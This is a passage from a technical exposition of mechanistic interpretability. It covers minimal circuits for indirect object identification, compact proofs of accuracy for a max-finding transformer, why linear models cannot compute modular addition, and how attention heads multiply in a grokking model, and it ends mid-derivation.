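In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) trained equally small models on a task from research on GPT-2 Small. A typical sentence mentions John and Mary, then says that John gave a drink to someone, and stops just before the recipient's name. The next word should be "Mary", the name that has appeared only once. GPT-2 Small solves this with a chain of heads in several layers. Adhikari reduced the sentence to a start marker, two different names, one of those names again, and an end marker where the model has to answer.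 There are six names and 60 possible sequences. The models have no MLP or layer normalisation, and their residual stream has only eight dimensions.

With one head, the model gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. With two heads, each half the size, it had the same number of weights but answered every sequence correctly. All 60 sequences were in every training batch, so this shows that the model can represent the solution, but not that it generalises to new cases.

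One of the two heads attends to the first two names and adds both to the logits. The other adds approximately the difference between the right name and the wrong one, so in the sum the wrong name roughly cancels and the right one is left. This division is only approximate, since the contrasting head also adds some of the right name directly. Adhikari replaced all names with one averaged embedding to see what depends on position alone. The adding head's attention pattern stayed the same, while the contrasting head attended mostly to the repeated name's second position.

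Adhikari also summarized the eigenvalues of both circuits by dividing their sum by the sum of their magnitudes, which gives a number from −1 to 1. For the QK circuits, this number was −0.06 in the adding head and −0.65 in the contrasting head, which Adhikari interprets as strong suppression. This is weak evidence because the answer depends only on attention from the end marker, which is one row of the QK table, while the eigenvalues depend on all the rows.

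According to the paper, the contrasting head attends to the repetition and to whichever earlier name is not repeated. A one-layer model cannot do this in every individual sequence. "John Mary John" and "John Mary Mary" have the same first two tokens, so those two positions receive the same scores from the end marker in both sequences. The ratio between the attention weights on those positions must therefore also be the same, although the unrepeated name is Mary in the first sequence and John in the second.

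It can be true on average, because of the softmax. Suppose that $e^s$ is 9 for John and 1 for Mary in every position. In "John Mary Mary", John gets 82 per cent of the attention. In "John Mary John", the first John gets only 47 per cent, because the second John gets the same share. Averaged over both orders of the names, the name that is not repeated gets 44 per cent and the first mention of the repeated name gets 28 per cent. This may also be how a version without position embeddings reached an accuracy of about 70 per cent.

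Adhikari presents the task as one that skip-trigrams cannot solve and the result as an extension of Shlegeris's argument. That depends on whether a skip-trigram may include a position. If it may, as in Shlegeris's definition, a simple sum solves the task. Each name gets one point for each appearance in the first two places and loses one for an appearance in the third, so the name that appears once has one point and every other name has zero. If positions don't count, no sum over the tokens can solve the task. The four strings remain the clearer case, because even position-specific skip-trigrams fail on them.

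## An attention-only model that finds the largest of several numbers

A list of skip-trigrams leaves out the competition between tokens in the softmax. A model that outputs the largest of several numbers relies mostly on this competition. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 such models that differ only in their random seed. They worked out how the models find the answer, then used that explanation to prove a minimum accuracy for each one.

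Each model receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. It has one layer with a single attention head, and both the head and the residual stream have 32 dimensions. There is no MLP, layer normalisation or bias, so the softmax is the only non-linear step. Training used 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5 per cent of the 16.8 million possible ones. On average, the models answer 99.92 per cent of all possible sequences correctly.

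### Five tables

Path expansion splits the logits into a direct path and the head's contribution, as in the language models. Here the position vectors are part of the residual stream, so they also enter the OV circuit. To separate their effect, Gross and colleagues write each position vector $p_i$ as the average $\bar p$ of all four plus a deviation $p_i - \bar p$. They add the average to the number embeddings and put the deviations in separate tables. The model gives its answer at the last position, whose vector is $p_3$. In the table below, adding a vector to $W_E$ means adding it to every column, and the scores include the usual division by the square root of the head size.

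| Combined matrix | Shape | What it relates | Typical values |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(W_E+p_3)^\top W_Q^\top W_K (W_E+\bar p)$ | 64 × 64 | last number and attended number to a score | rises by 1.236 when the attended number rises by 1 |
| $(W_E+p_3)^\top W_Q^\top W_K (p_i-\bar p)$ | 64 × 4 | last number and attended position to a score | 0.31 |
| $W_U W_O W_V (W_E+\bar p)$ | 64 × 64 | attended number to logits | own logit 21.68 above the others |
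| $W_U W_O W_V (p_i-\bar p)$ | 64 × 4 | attended position to logits | negligible |
| $W_U (W_E+p_3)$ | 64 × 64 | last number directly to logits | 2.54 |

The first table is very close to rank one. A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into rank-one pieces and gives the size of each, called its singular value. This table's largest singular value is about 7,800 and its second largest is about 13. The largest piece hardly depends on the last number, so the head attends more to larger numbers whatever the last number is. Setting the position scores to zero left the average accuracy at 99.93 per cent, so position has almost no influence.

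The third table copies the attended number. For attended numbers above about 6, the largest entry is the one for the number itself. This doesn't hold for smaller numbers, but they are the right answer only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01 per cent of sequences.

### From scores to the winning logit

A shorter example with three numbers, 10, 12 and 11, shows how the tables work together. It uses the average values above and ignores positions and the direct path. Only differences between scores matter, so we can set the score of 10 to zero. Then 11 has a score of 1.236 and 12 has a score of 2.472. Suppose each number adds 21.68 to its own logit through the OV circuit and nothing to the others.

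| Number | Score | Exponential of the score | Attention weight | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.061 | 1.3 |
| 12 | 2.472 | 11.85 | 0.727 | 15.8 |
| 11 | 1.236 | 3.44 | 0.211 | 4.6 |

The model outputs 12. The OV circuit treats the three numbers alike, so they would tie at 7.2 if the attention weights were equal. The softmax breaks the tie by multiplying the attention weight by 3.44 for each increase of 1.236 in the score.

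With these values, one 12 outweighs up to three copies of 11, but four copies would outweigh it. The model has only four inputs, so at most three copies of 11 can appear with a 12. The hardest case is a sequence such as 12, 11, 11, 11, where the logit of 12 is 11.6 and that of 11 is 10.1. The direct path, with entries of about 2.5, could reverse this difference of 1.5.

Training produced a model that uses selective attention, but the task does not require it. Suppose the head always gave each of three numbers a weight of one third, and its OV table could hold any entries. For each number, the table could hold −300 for every smaller answer and 0 for the rest, while the direct path added −c to the score of each answer c. Given 10, 12 and 11, the answer 11 would score −111, because only 12 exceeds it and contributes −300/3 = −100. The answer 12 would score −12 and 13 would score −13, so the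 model would output 12.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

Researchers usually check an explanation by ablation, removing the parts of the model that are unimportant according to the explanation and measuring accuracy again. Gross and colleagues use a stricter test. They write a computation that takes a model's weights and returns a lower bound on its accuracy over all 16.8 million sequences, and they prove that the bound holds for any weights. The proof must assume that the unexplained parts take the worst possible values, whereas an ablation sets them to zero or to an average.

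Gross and colleagues judge a proof by its length and by the tightness of its bound. They approximate length by the number of arithmetic operations in the computation, and measure tightness by dividing the bound by the model's true accuracy. An empty proof shows only that the accuracy is at least 0 per cent. A brute-force proof runs the model on every sequence and obtains the exact accuracy, but takes about $2^{47}$ operations, or 140 trillion. A good explanation should make it possible to prove a high bound with far fewer operations. The researchers tried 102 proof strategies on all 151 models: brute force, a "cubic" proof, and 100 variants of a shorter proof.

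Any such proof has to deal with the softmax. One valid simplification is to assume that all the attention goes to the most harmful number, since a weighted average cannot exceed its largest member. This gives a bound of 0 per cent, because under that assumption the model never attends to the maximum.

The cubic proof uses a finer result. Gross and colleagues prove that in the sequence 7, 9, 12, 10, the head's contribution to any wrong answer's lead over 12 lies between its values in 7, 7, 12, 10 and 9, 9, 12, 10. If the model gets both of these simpler sequences right, even after allowing for the worst effect of position, it must also get the mixed one right. So if $n$ of the numbers below 12 pass this check, the proof covers all $3n^2$ sequences that have 12 as their maximum, 10 in last place and the other two numbers drawn from those $n$.

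The proof checks only combinations of a maximum, a last number and one other number, so the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes about $2^{25}$ operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3 per cent. The bound covers every valid sequence, including the great majority that were not in the training data. This partly meets Olah's demand for explanations that hold on unfamiliar inputs, though only within a fixed set of 64 tokens. The proofs also assume exact arithmetic, and Gross and colleagues leave the rounding errors of real computers to future work.

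The cubic proof's advantage over brute force grows with the length of the input. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models, most of them on 5, 10 or 20 numbers from the same range. For 20 numbers, brute force would take about $2^{148}$ operations, roughly $2^{70}$ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and gave bounds of 94.1, 91.4 and 88.4 per cent for 5, 10 and 20 numbers respectively.

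### Cheaper proofs with looser bounds

A proof that uses less than cubic compute cannot check every combination of three numbers. The subcubic strategies rely on the head attending more to larger numbers. They group all numbers at least some gap $g$ below the maximum, and assume both the most harmful attention and the most harmful OV output that any number in the group could produce. The proof counts a sequence as an error if it contains a number that is below the maximum by less than $g$.

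The gap alone limits the bound. If the proof uses the same gap $g$ for every sequence, it can cover at most about $((65-g)/64)^4$ of them, which is 72 per cent for a gap of 6 and 32 per cent for a gap of 17. Gross and colleagues instead let the gap vary with the maximum, the last number and the number of smaller entries.

Assuming the worst about two quantities separately can also be wasteful. Suppose that one component adds $y$ to a logit difference and another subtracts $y$, where $y$ is a number from 0 to 63. The sum is always zero, but the separate minimums, 0 and −63, add up to −63. Gross and colleagues reduce this waste by moving the average of one component into the other before taking the minimums:

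$$\min_{x,y,z}\,[f(x,y)+g(y,z)] \;\ge\; \min_{y,z}\,[\bar f(y)+g(y,z)] + \min_{x,y}\,[f(x,y)-\bar f(y)]$$

Here $\bar f(y)$ is the average of $f$ over $x$. In the example, $\bar f(y)=y$ cancels the $-y$, so the bound is zero. This step raises the accuracy guaranteed by the basic sub-cubic proof from 34.9 to 70.2 per cent. The table gives the average bound over the 151 models, with operation counts rounded to the nearest power of two.

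| Proof | Operations | Lower bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank QK table | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Sub-cubic, low-rank direct path | $2^{21}$ | 63.3% |
| Sub-cubic, both low-rank | $2^{21}$ | 61.0% |
| QK factors never multiplied together | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |
| The same, also for the direct path | $2^{21}$ | 28.3% |

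The last five proofs save almost no computation at this size. They would save more with a larger vocabulary, but would still require multiplying out the OV table in full. Gross and colleagues found no way to bound that table with less computation, and they connect this to a gap in their understanding of how a head with only 32 dimensions copies 64 different numbers.

They also count how many free numbers each proof leaves unexplained. For brute force this is $2^{30}$, one for each possible answer to each sequence. For the cubic proof it is about $2^{14}$, roughly the number of entries in the five tables, and the proofs that need less computation leave $2^{12}$ or $2^{13}$. The proofs that use more of the explanation are shorter but have looser bounds. The bounds loosen because of lost detail rather than understanding itself, since a shorter description of a model nearly always leaves something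 out and the proof has to assume the worst about whatever is missing.

Comparisons at a fixed proof length support this reading. Proofs that replace the QK table with a rank-one approximation gave tighter bounds for models whose table was closer to rank one. In the strategy with the clearest trend, the ratio of the first two singular values accounted for 41 per cent of the variation in tightness.

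### Why small errors accumulate

The large drop in the table, from 67.5 to 31.6 per cent, comes from the QK circuit. Multiplying the circuit's four factors together would take too much compute for the least compute-intensive proofs, so they approximate each factor by a low-rank matrix and bound the effect of the remainders.

Each remainder is small and looks like random noise. In the real product, positive and negative contributions mostly cancel, so the total error is small too. But a proof needs a reason why they cancel, and Gross and colleagues know of none that takes less computation to check than the multiplication itself. When they assumed the worst about how the errors in the factors combine, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the resulting guarantee on accuracy useless.

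A more careful inequality keeps the cheapest proofs from failing completely. Since the softmax depends only on differences between scores, it is enough to bound those differences. For a row vector $a$ and a matrix $B$,

$$\max_{i,j}\big[(aB)_i-(aB)_j\big] \;\le\; \sum_k |a_k|\,\max_{i,j}\,(B_{k,i}-B_{k,j})$$

One can apply this repeatedly to a product of several matrices without multiplying them, but taking absolute values discards the signs, so any cancellation is lost.

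This adds up quickly. Suppose every entry of the four remainders were randomly 1 or −1. Each multiplication sums 32 terms, and a sum of 32 random signs typically has a size of about $\sqrt{32}\approx 5.7$ but can reach 32. Multiplying four matrices takes three such sums, so the entries of the product are typically about 181 but could be as large as 32,768. The worst case is therefore 181 times the typical size, and each further matrix would multiply this ratio by about 5.7.

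The uncertainty matters because the head's scores for neighbouring numbers differ by only 1.236. If the proof allowed for an error of 20 in the score differences, it could not rule out that the head gives a higher score to a number 16 below the maximum than to the maximum itself. The proof would need a gap of at least 17, which would limit the bound to 32 per cent even if the model never makes such a mistake.

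A loose bound therefore does not show that the explanation is wrong. The explanation that the model attends to the largest number and copies it fits the ablation and the cubic proof well, but it lacks a short argument that the rest of the weights cannot interfere. Gross and colleagues suspect that for many networks there is no short explanation of why errors don't build up. They also concede that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insight into the models.

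### Later work on the noise problem

Gross and colleagues suggest arguing about how errors typically combine instead of assuming the worst case. This would allow for errors cancelling out but would no longer give a strict guarantee. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded their project, works in this direction. In *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, ARC says it hopes to use mathematical explanations, rather than ones written in words, to verify that a network will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations.

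Other researchers kept strict proofs and looked for better explanations, and some have applied the same measure to an MLP. Wu and colleagues (2025) studied networks that compute group operations, such as modular addition. According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), they found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* itself addresses another limitation, that someone has to write a new proof by hand for every model and task. It starts from a crosscoder, a separately trained network that describes the activations in many layers of a model with one shared list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. The proof compares the model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction, layer by layer. If $\varepsilon_{l-1}$ is the largest possible error before layer $l$, then

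$$\varepsilon_l \le K_l\,\varepsilon_{l-1} + \delta_l$$

where $K_l$ is the most by which the layer can stretch a difference between two inputs, and $\delta_l$ is the new error that arises in the layer. The errors accumulate here too. If every layer could triple a difference, an initial error of 1 could grow to 81 after four layers, even with no new errors.

Part of $\delta_l$ comes from features that interact in a non-linear step. In an MLP, the paper approximates the input to each neuron by the contribution of its largest feature and treats the other contributions as error. For an ordinary crosscoder on a language model with 33 million parameters, the largest feature accounts for only 30 per cent of the total on average. Penalizing the other features during training raised this share to 60 per cent with almost no loss in reconstruction quality.

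In one MLP layer, keeping only the largest feature at each neuron preserved 63 per cent of the full reconstruction's performance with a moderate penalty and 10 per cent with no penalty. A stronger penalty concentrated the computation further but halved the quality of the full reconstruction in that layer. The method gives meaningful bounds within a single MLP layer, but errors accumulate across the whole model and are still too large for it to guarantee anything there.

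## Why modular addition cannot be computed by linear maps alone

A model with constant attention and no MLP can find the largest of several numbers, because suitable tables add up to the right answer. No such tables exist for modular addition, the adding model's task, for any modulus P ≥ 2. Ordinary addition is linear, but linear maps fail here because modular addition wraps around. With P = 113, for example, 112 + 0 gives 112, but 112 + 1 gives 0.

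### Additive logits

To remove the softmax from the adding model, we can fix the attention weights on a and b at one half, as Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, do in the transformers they study. If we also delete the ReLU, only matrix products and sums remain. With $t_0$ and $t_1$ for the one-hot vectors of a and b, the equations of the model reduce to

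$$\text{logits} = M\,(t_0+t_1) + m, \qquad M = \tfrac12\, W_U\,(I + W_{out}W_{in})\sum_j W_O^j W_V^j W_E$$

The vector $m$ collects everything that is the same for all inputs: the "=" token, the position vectors and the biases. The logit of answer c is therefore $M_{c,a} + M_{c,b} + m_c$.

More linear layers would not change this form, because their matrices would also multiply into one. Yip and colleagues compare how many parameters describe a stack of layers with and without ReLUs. For $k$ square matrices of $m^2$ entries each, a linear stack takes $m^2$ numbers to describe, while a stack with a ReLU after each matrix takes $km^2$.

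A model with separate embeddings for the first and second number has slightly more freedom. The general form is

$$\text{logit}_c(a,b) = f_c(a) + g_c(b)$$

where $f_c$ and $g_c$ can be any tables of P numbers, and constants such as $m_c$ are part of $f_c$. Logits of this form are additive. The softmax that turns logits into probabilities at the very end does not help, since it leaves their order unchanged.

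### The proof

Suppose that additive logits give the right answer on every pair, and let c and d be two different answers. Exactly P pairs have the answer c, and each value of a and each value of b occurs in exactly one of them. For example, when P = 3, the pairs with answer 0 are (0,0), (1,2) and (2,1).

Now add up the logit of c over these P pairs. Since each a and each b occurs once, the total is $F_c + G_c$, where $F_c = \sum_a f_c(a)$ and $G_c = \sum_b g_c(b)$ are sums over all tokens. The logit of d over the same pairs adds up to $F_d + G_d$. The model is right on each pair, so c has a higher logit than d every time, and therefore

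$$F_c + G_c > F_d + G_d$$

The P pairs whose answer is d also contain each a and each b once, so the two totals are the same as before. But on these pairs d must have the higher logit, which requires

$$F_d + G_d > F_c + G_c$$

The two inequalities contradict each other, so no additive logits are correct on every pair. The argument applies to linear models of any width or depth.

### Exclusive-or and other groups

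For P = 2, the task is exclusive-or, where the answer is 1 if exactly one of the two inputs is 1. This is the standard example of a task that a perceptron, an early single-layer network, cannot do. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) traces the argument to Minsky and Papert's 1969 critique. Shlegeris's four strings are the same problem, with A and C as 0, B and D as 1, T as the answer 0 and F as the answer 1, so the inequalities that ruled out skip-trigrams for his strings also rule out a perceptron.

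The four inputs are the corners of a square, and *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) points out that no straight line separates the two corners with answer 1 from the two with answer 0. A hidden layer can compute the answer as $\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$, where $s = a + b$. This expression equals 0, 1 and 0 for $s$ = 0, 1 and 2.

The proof uses only one fact about addition modulo P, that every answer appears exactly once in each row and column of the table of sums. Tables with this property are called Latin squares. Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* that the multiplication table of every group is a Latin square. A group is a set with an associative operation that has a neutral element and can always be undone. For example, the ways of shuffling a deck of cards form a group whose operation is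 doing one shuffle after another. So the proof covers every group with at least two elements. It does not apply to finding the larger of two numbers, because the row for the highest number contains that number in every column.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studies networks that learn group multiplication tables and whose only non-linear step is a ReLU. The paper therefore merges the embedding with the linear layer after it and treats each neuron's input as a sum of two numbers, one from each group element. Without the ReLU, these networks would fail on every such table.

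A non-linear step is necessary for all Latin squares, but it does not make them all learnable. Gu and colleagues trained ReLU networks on tables of addition modulo 97 with the rows, columns and answers shuffled. The networks eventually generalised in all 30 runs, with a median accuracy of 100.0 per cent on unseen pairs. Another 24 runs used Latin squares assembled at random. These networks fitted their training pairs but ended with accuracy below 0.14 per cent on unseen ones, compared with about 1 per cent for random guessing. They can do worse than guessing because an answer that has already appeared in the same row or column is always wrong.

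### How close a linear model can come

The proof rules out perfect accuracy, but a linear model can do far better than chance. For P = 113, assign each answer c a place $q_c$ on the number line: $q_c = c$ for answers from 56 to 112, and $q_c = c + 113$ for answers from 0 to 55. The places run from 56 to 168. Let

$$\text{logit}_c(a,b) = 2q_c(a+b) - q_c^2 = (a+b)^2 - (q_c - a - b)^2$$

The first form is additive, and the second shows that the highest-scoring answer is the one whose place is closest to a + b. This answer is correct whenever the ordinary sum lies between 56 and 168, which is the case for 9,577 of the 12,769 pairs, or 75 per cent, compared with 0.9 per cent by chance.

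The proof also implies that at most one answer can be right on all its pairs, since any two such answers would lead to the contradiction. A linear model therefore gets at least 112 pairs wrong, and its best possible accuracy is between 75 and 99.1 per cent.

These networks usually train on cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the right answer. *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* (Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, 2026) uses the fact that a uniform guess has a cross-entropy of log P, about 4.73 for P = 113. Additive logits cannot achieve a lower loss than this when averaged over all pairs.

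To see this, fix a and let b run through all its values. The right answer then runs through every c once, so the average of $f_c(a)$ at the right answer is the same as its average over all answers. The same is true of $g_c(b)$. Averaged over all pairs, the right answer's logit is therefore no higher than the mean logit. The loss on a single pair satisfies

$$\log\sum_c e^{\text{logit}_c} - \text{logit}_{\text{right}} \;\ge\; \log P + \overline{\text{logit}} - \text{logit}_{\text{right}}$$

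where the bar means the average over the P answers. The last two terms cancel in the average over pairs, leaving log P. Equality requires all answers to have the same logit on every pair. If we trained a linear model to the lowest possible loss on all 12,769 pairs, it would end up with no preference between answers at all, although logits with 75 per cent accuracy exist. Those logits have a high loss because they are confidently wrong on the remaining pairs. For 0 + 0, the right answer trails the answer 56 by 9,633.

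Both arguments require complete sets of pairs. A linear model might therefore still fit a training set containing only 30 per cent of the table, but it cannot be correct on the whole table.

A few neurons are enough to correct the number-line solution. With $s = a + b$, the expression

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s) - 113\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-112) + 113\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-113)$$

equals $s$ up to 112 and $s - 113$ from 113 onwards, which is the remainder itself. The logits can then be $2cr - c^2$, where $r$ is this remainder. Researchers have not generally found this solution in trained networks. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes a regularity across many studies of modular addition, in which the embeddings form a circle.

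### The same contradiction on a circle

On a circle, wrap-around comes for free. For P = 5, place the number n at an angle of 72n degrees, so that 0 to 4 lie at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. Adding numbers modulo 5 then means adding angles. But a linear model adds vectors, and the sum of two vectors of equal length points halfway between them:

$$\begin{pmatrix}\cos\alpha+\cos\beta\\ \sin\alpha+\sin\beta\end{pmatrix} = 2\cos\tfrac{\alpha-\beta}{2}\begin{pmatrix}\cos\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\\ \sin\frac{\alpha+\beta}{2}\end{pmatrix}$$

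If the factor in front is negative, the vector points the opposite way. The table shows the result for the five pairs whose answer is 3.

| Pairs | Direction of the summed embedding | Length | Direction doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,2) and (2,1) | 108° | 1.618 | 216° |
| (4,4) | 288° | 2.000 | 576° = 216° |
| (0,3) and (3,0) | 288° | 0.618 | 576° = 216° |

The summed vectors for (1,2) and (4,4) point in opposite directions, although both pairs have the answer 3. A linear readout takes the dot product of the summed vector with a fixed vector for each answer, so any fixed vector that raises the logit of 3 on (1,2) lowers it on (4,4). Adding a constant to the logit of 3 would raise it on both pairs, but also on the 20 pairs where 3 is wrong.

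The totals from the proof appear here too. Two vectors of length 1.618 point towards 108°, for a total of 3.236. The other three, of lengths 2.000, 0.618 and 0.618, point in the opposite direction and also total 3.236. The five vectors therefore add up to zero. The same is true for every other answer, so on average the readout cannot distinguish one answer from another.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes the general pattern. It averages the two embeddings, which gives a vector half as long as their sum but in the same direction. The averages for all pairs with the same answer lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so a model has to treat the two ends of each line alike. Doubling the angle does this, because directions 180° apart become 360° apart and therefore coincide. In the example, every doubled angle is 216°, the position of 3. But doubling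 is not linear. The simplest formula for it turns $(x, y)$ into $(x^2-y^2,\; 2xy)$, which contains squares and a product.

### Linear in the tokens and linear in computed features

Nanda and colleagues explain the adding model with an algorithm whose first and last steps are both linear, which might seem to contradict the proof. The algorithm uses waves at several frequencies. For one of them, with $w = w_k$, it relies on the addition formula for the cosine, familiar from the Fourier basis, and on two further identities:

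$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The first step computes $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$ from $a$, and the same for $b$. This step is linear in the one-hot tokens, even though cosine is not a linear function of the number $a$. A matrix can store any list of 113 values, and multiplying it by a one-hot vector selects one of them.

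The last step uses the third identity to compute the logit of each answer c. Since $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are constants for each c, a matrix can store them. A linear map can therefore compute the logits once the features $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ have been computed. In the example with P = 5, these features are −0.809 and −0.588 for both (1,2) and (4,4). The answer 3 gets a logit of 1, its neighbours 2 and 4 get 0.309, and 0 and 1 get −0.809.

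The non-linear part is the middle step, which turns separate waves in a and b into waves in a + b. The first two identities need products of a function of a with a function of b, and no additive function contains such products. Additive functions use only 225 of the 12,769 members of the two-variable Fourier basis, those that are constant in at least one variable. The waves in a + b are built only from the other members, so the best additive approximation to $\cos(w(a+b))$ is zero everywhere and explains none of the variance.

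Kumar and Sankaranarayanan measure how much of the variation in a network's neuron activations lies in functions of a + b alone. In their ReLU network with one hidden layer, the inputs to the neurons are additive, so this share is exactly zero before the ReLU. For P = 31, the share after the ReLU rose during training from about 0.02 to 0.12, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90 per cent. Even at that accuracy, most of the variation in activations lay outside functions of a + b.

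Whether a task is linear also depends on how the input is encoded. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026) writes modular addition as

$$\text{output}_c = \sum_s x_s\, y_{c-s}$$

where $x$ and $y$ are the one-hot vectors of the two numbers and $c - s$ wraps around. This is bilinear, since each term multiplies an entry of one vector by an entry of the other. If the model received a single one-hot vector with an entry for each of the 12,769 pairs, one matrix would solve the task, but it would be a lookup table with 1.44 million entries, over six times as many as the adding model has weights.

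Several components of a network can supply the missing products. An attention head multiplies attention weights by value vectors. A squared activation function produces the term $2uv$ when it expands $(u+v)^2$, and *Grokking modular arithmetic* (2023) gives explicit cosine weights for a network that solves the task this way. ReLU never multiplies two inputs, but its bend at zero is enough. Two ReLUs make an absolute value, $|u| = \mathrm{ReLU}(u) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-u)$, which is the same for $u$ and $-u$, and Zhong and colleagues describe an algorithm that needs no other non-linearity. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a layer of ReLU neurons with suitable cosine weights and random phases gives the right sum with probability approaching 1 as the number of neurons grows.

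## Attention heads in a transformer trained on modular addition

A transformer can compute the products it needs for modular addition with attention heads or ReLU neurons. The modular addition model that Nanda and colleagues published in January 2023 has both. Their appendices show that two of its four heads multiply, each at a single frequency. The other two appear to combine into a linear map.

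Nanda and colleagues' model has four heads and 512 ReLU neurons. They trained it for 40,000 steps, each on the whole training set of about 3,830 pairs, with weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero. The model memorised its training pairs within about 1,400 steps but failed on unseen pairs until around step 10,000, when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking, and the setup is now a standard one for studying it. *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking* (Hampton, Khan and Khan, 2026) uses an almost identical transformer as its baseline.

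Later parts of the trained model use five of the six frequencies in the embedding matrix, called the key frequencies: k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The analysis of the heads covers only this training run. For four other runs with different random seeds, Nanda and colleagues report the key frequencies and the waves that the MLP computes, so it remains open whether the heads in those runs divide the work in the same way.

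### One lookup table per head

The model gives its answer at the "=" position, so only the attention from that position matters. Its vector $x_2$ is the same for every input, which makes each head's query a constant. The score of position $i$ is then

$$s_i = x_2^\top W_Q^\top W_K\,(W_E\,t_i + p_i) = C[t_i] + D_i, \qquad C = x_2^\top W_Q^\top W_K W_E$$

Here $C$ is a list of 113 numbers, one for each possible token, and $D_i$ is a constant for each position. A head's QK circuit also has 113 × 113 entries for pairs of numbers, but only the row for "=" affects the answer. Apart from the position constants, four lists with 452 numbers in total therefore determine all the attention that matters.

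The softmax still compares three positions. On average, however, "=" gives only 0.1 to 0.4 per cent of its attention to itself, and Nanda and colleagues found that removing this share did not affect performance. With two positions left, the softmax becomes a sigmoid function of the difference between their scores:

$$A_0 = \frac{e^{s_0}}{e^{s_0}+e^{s_1}} = \sigma(C[a]-C[b]), \qquad A_1 = 1 - A_0, \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

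This step drops the difference $D_0 - D_1$. This is reasonable because a + b equals b + a, so neither position should matter more than the other. Formulas centred on one half also describe the measured attention patterns well.

The competition between tokens that complicated the skip-trigram description also occurs here, since the attention on a depends on b. But only two tokens compete, so the difference between their attention scores describes the competition completely.

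For each head, Nanda and colleagues then fitted $C$ with a single wave, $F\cos(w_k a) + G\sin(w_k a)$. They also fitted the attention on the first number with

$$A_0 \approx \tfrac12 + g(a) - g(b), \qquad g(n) = \alpha\cos(w_k n) + \beta\sin(w_k n)$$

| Head | Frequency k | Variance of C explained by one wave | α | β | Variance of attention explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 | 99.02% | −0.26 | −0.14 | 99.03% |
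| 1 | 42 | 95.21% | 0.27 | −0.04 | 98.49% |
| 2 | 52 | 99.10% | 0.29 | −0.05 | 99.07% |
| 3 | 42 | 92.42% | −0.26 | 0.04 | 97.91% |

A table of 113 entries thus reduces to a frequency and two coefficients. The coefficients of heads 1 and 3 are almost exactly opposite, so when one of these heads attends more to a, the other attends more to b.

### A straight line in place of the sigmoid

The second fit contains no exponentials. It works because a straight line approximates the sigmoid well on the inputs that occur:

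$$\sigma(C[a]-C[b]) \approx \tfrac12 + E\,(C[a]-C[b])$$

where $E$ is a slope fitted for each head. The differences run roughly from −5 to 5. Over such a wide range a sigmoid is visibly curved: it rises from 0.5 at zero to 0.88 at 2, but only to 0.99 at 5. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the line explains 97.5 per cent of the variance.

One reason is that extreme differences are rare. If $C$ is a wave and the differences span −5 to 5, more than half the pairs fall between −2 and 2, and only about 13 per cent fall below −4 or above 4. At the extremes, the approximation gives impossible attention weights. For head 0, the coefficients in the table combine into a wave of size $\sqrt{0.26^2+0.14^2} \approx 0.295$, so the largest fitted weight is about 0.5 + 2 × 0.295 = 1.09, which makes the weight on the other number negative.

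These errors do not harm the model. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the sigmoid with the best-fitting line, the loss on unseen pairs fell from $2.41 \cdot 10^{-7}$ to $2.12 \cdot 10^{-7}$. This is a stronger test than the 97.5 per cent figure, because a small error in the attention could have had a large effect on the answers. The model therefore does not need the curvature of the softmax, though it still needs the attention weights to depend on the tokens, which is what allows a head to multiply.

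### How a head multiplies

Write $V[a] = W_O W_V W_E\,t_a$ for what a head adds to the residual stream when it attends fully to the number a. With the straight line in place of the sigmoid, the two attention weights are $\tfrac12 \pm E(C[a]-C[b])$, and the output of the head is

$$A_0 V[a] + A_1 V[b] = \tfrac12\,(V[a]+V[b]) + E\,(C[a]-C[b])(V[a]-V[b])$$

The position vectors also pass through the OV circuit, but they contribute only a constant and a multiple of $C[a]-C[b]$, both of which are additive.

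The first term on the right is what constant attention would give. The second is a product of two functions of the tokens, so it can contain parts that no linear map can produce. It is zero when a = b, because dividing attention differently between two copies of the same number doesn't change the result.

To see which products arise, choose the starting point of the wave so that $C[a] = \cos(wa)$, and let $V[a] = u\cos(wa) + v\sin(wa)$, where $u$ and $v$ are two fixed directions in the residual stream. Then $(C[a]-C[b])(V[a]-V[b])$ equals

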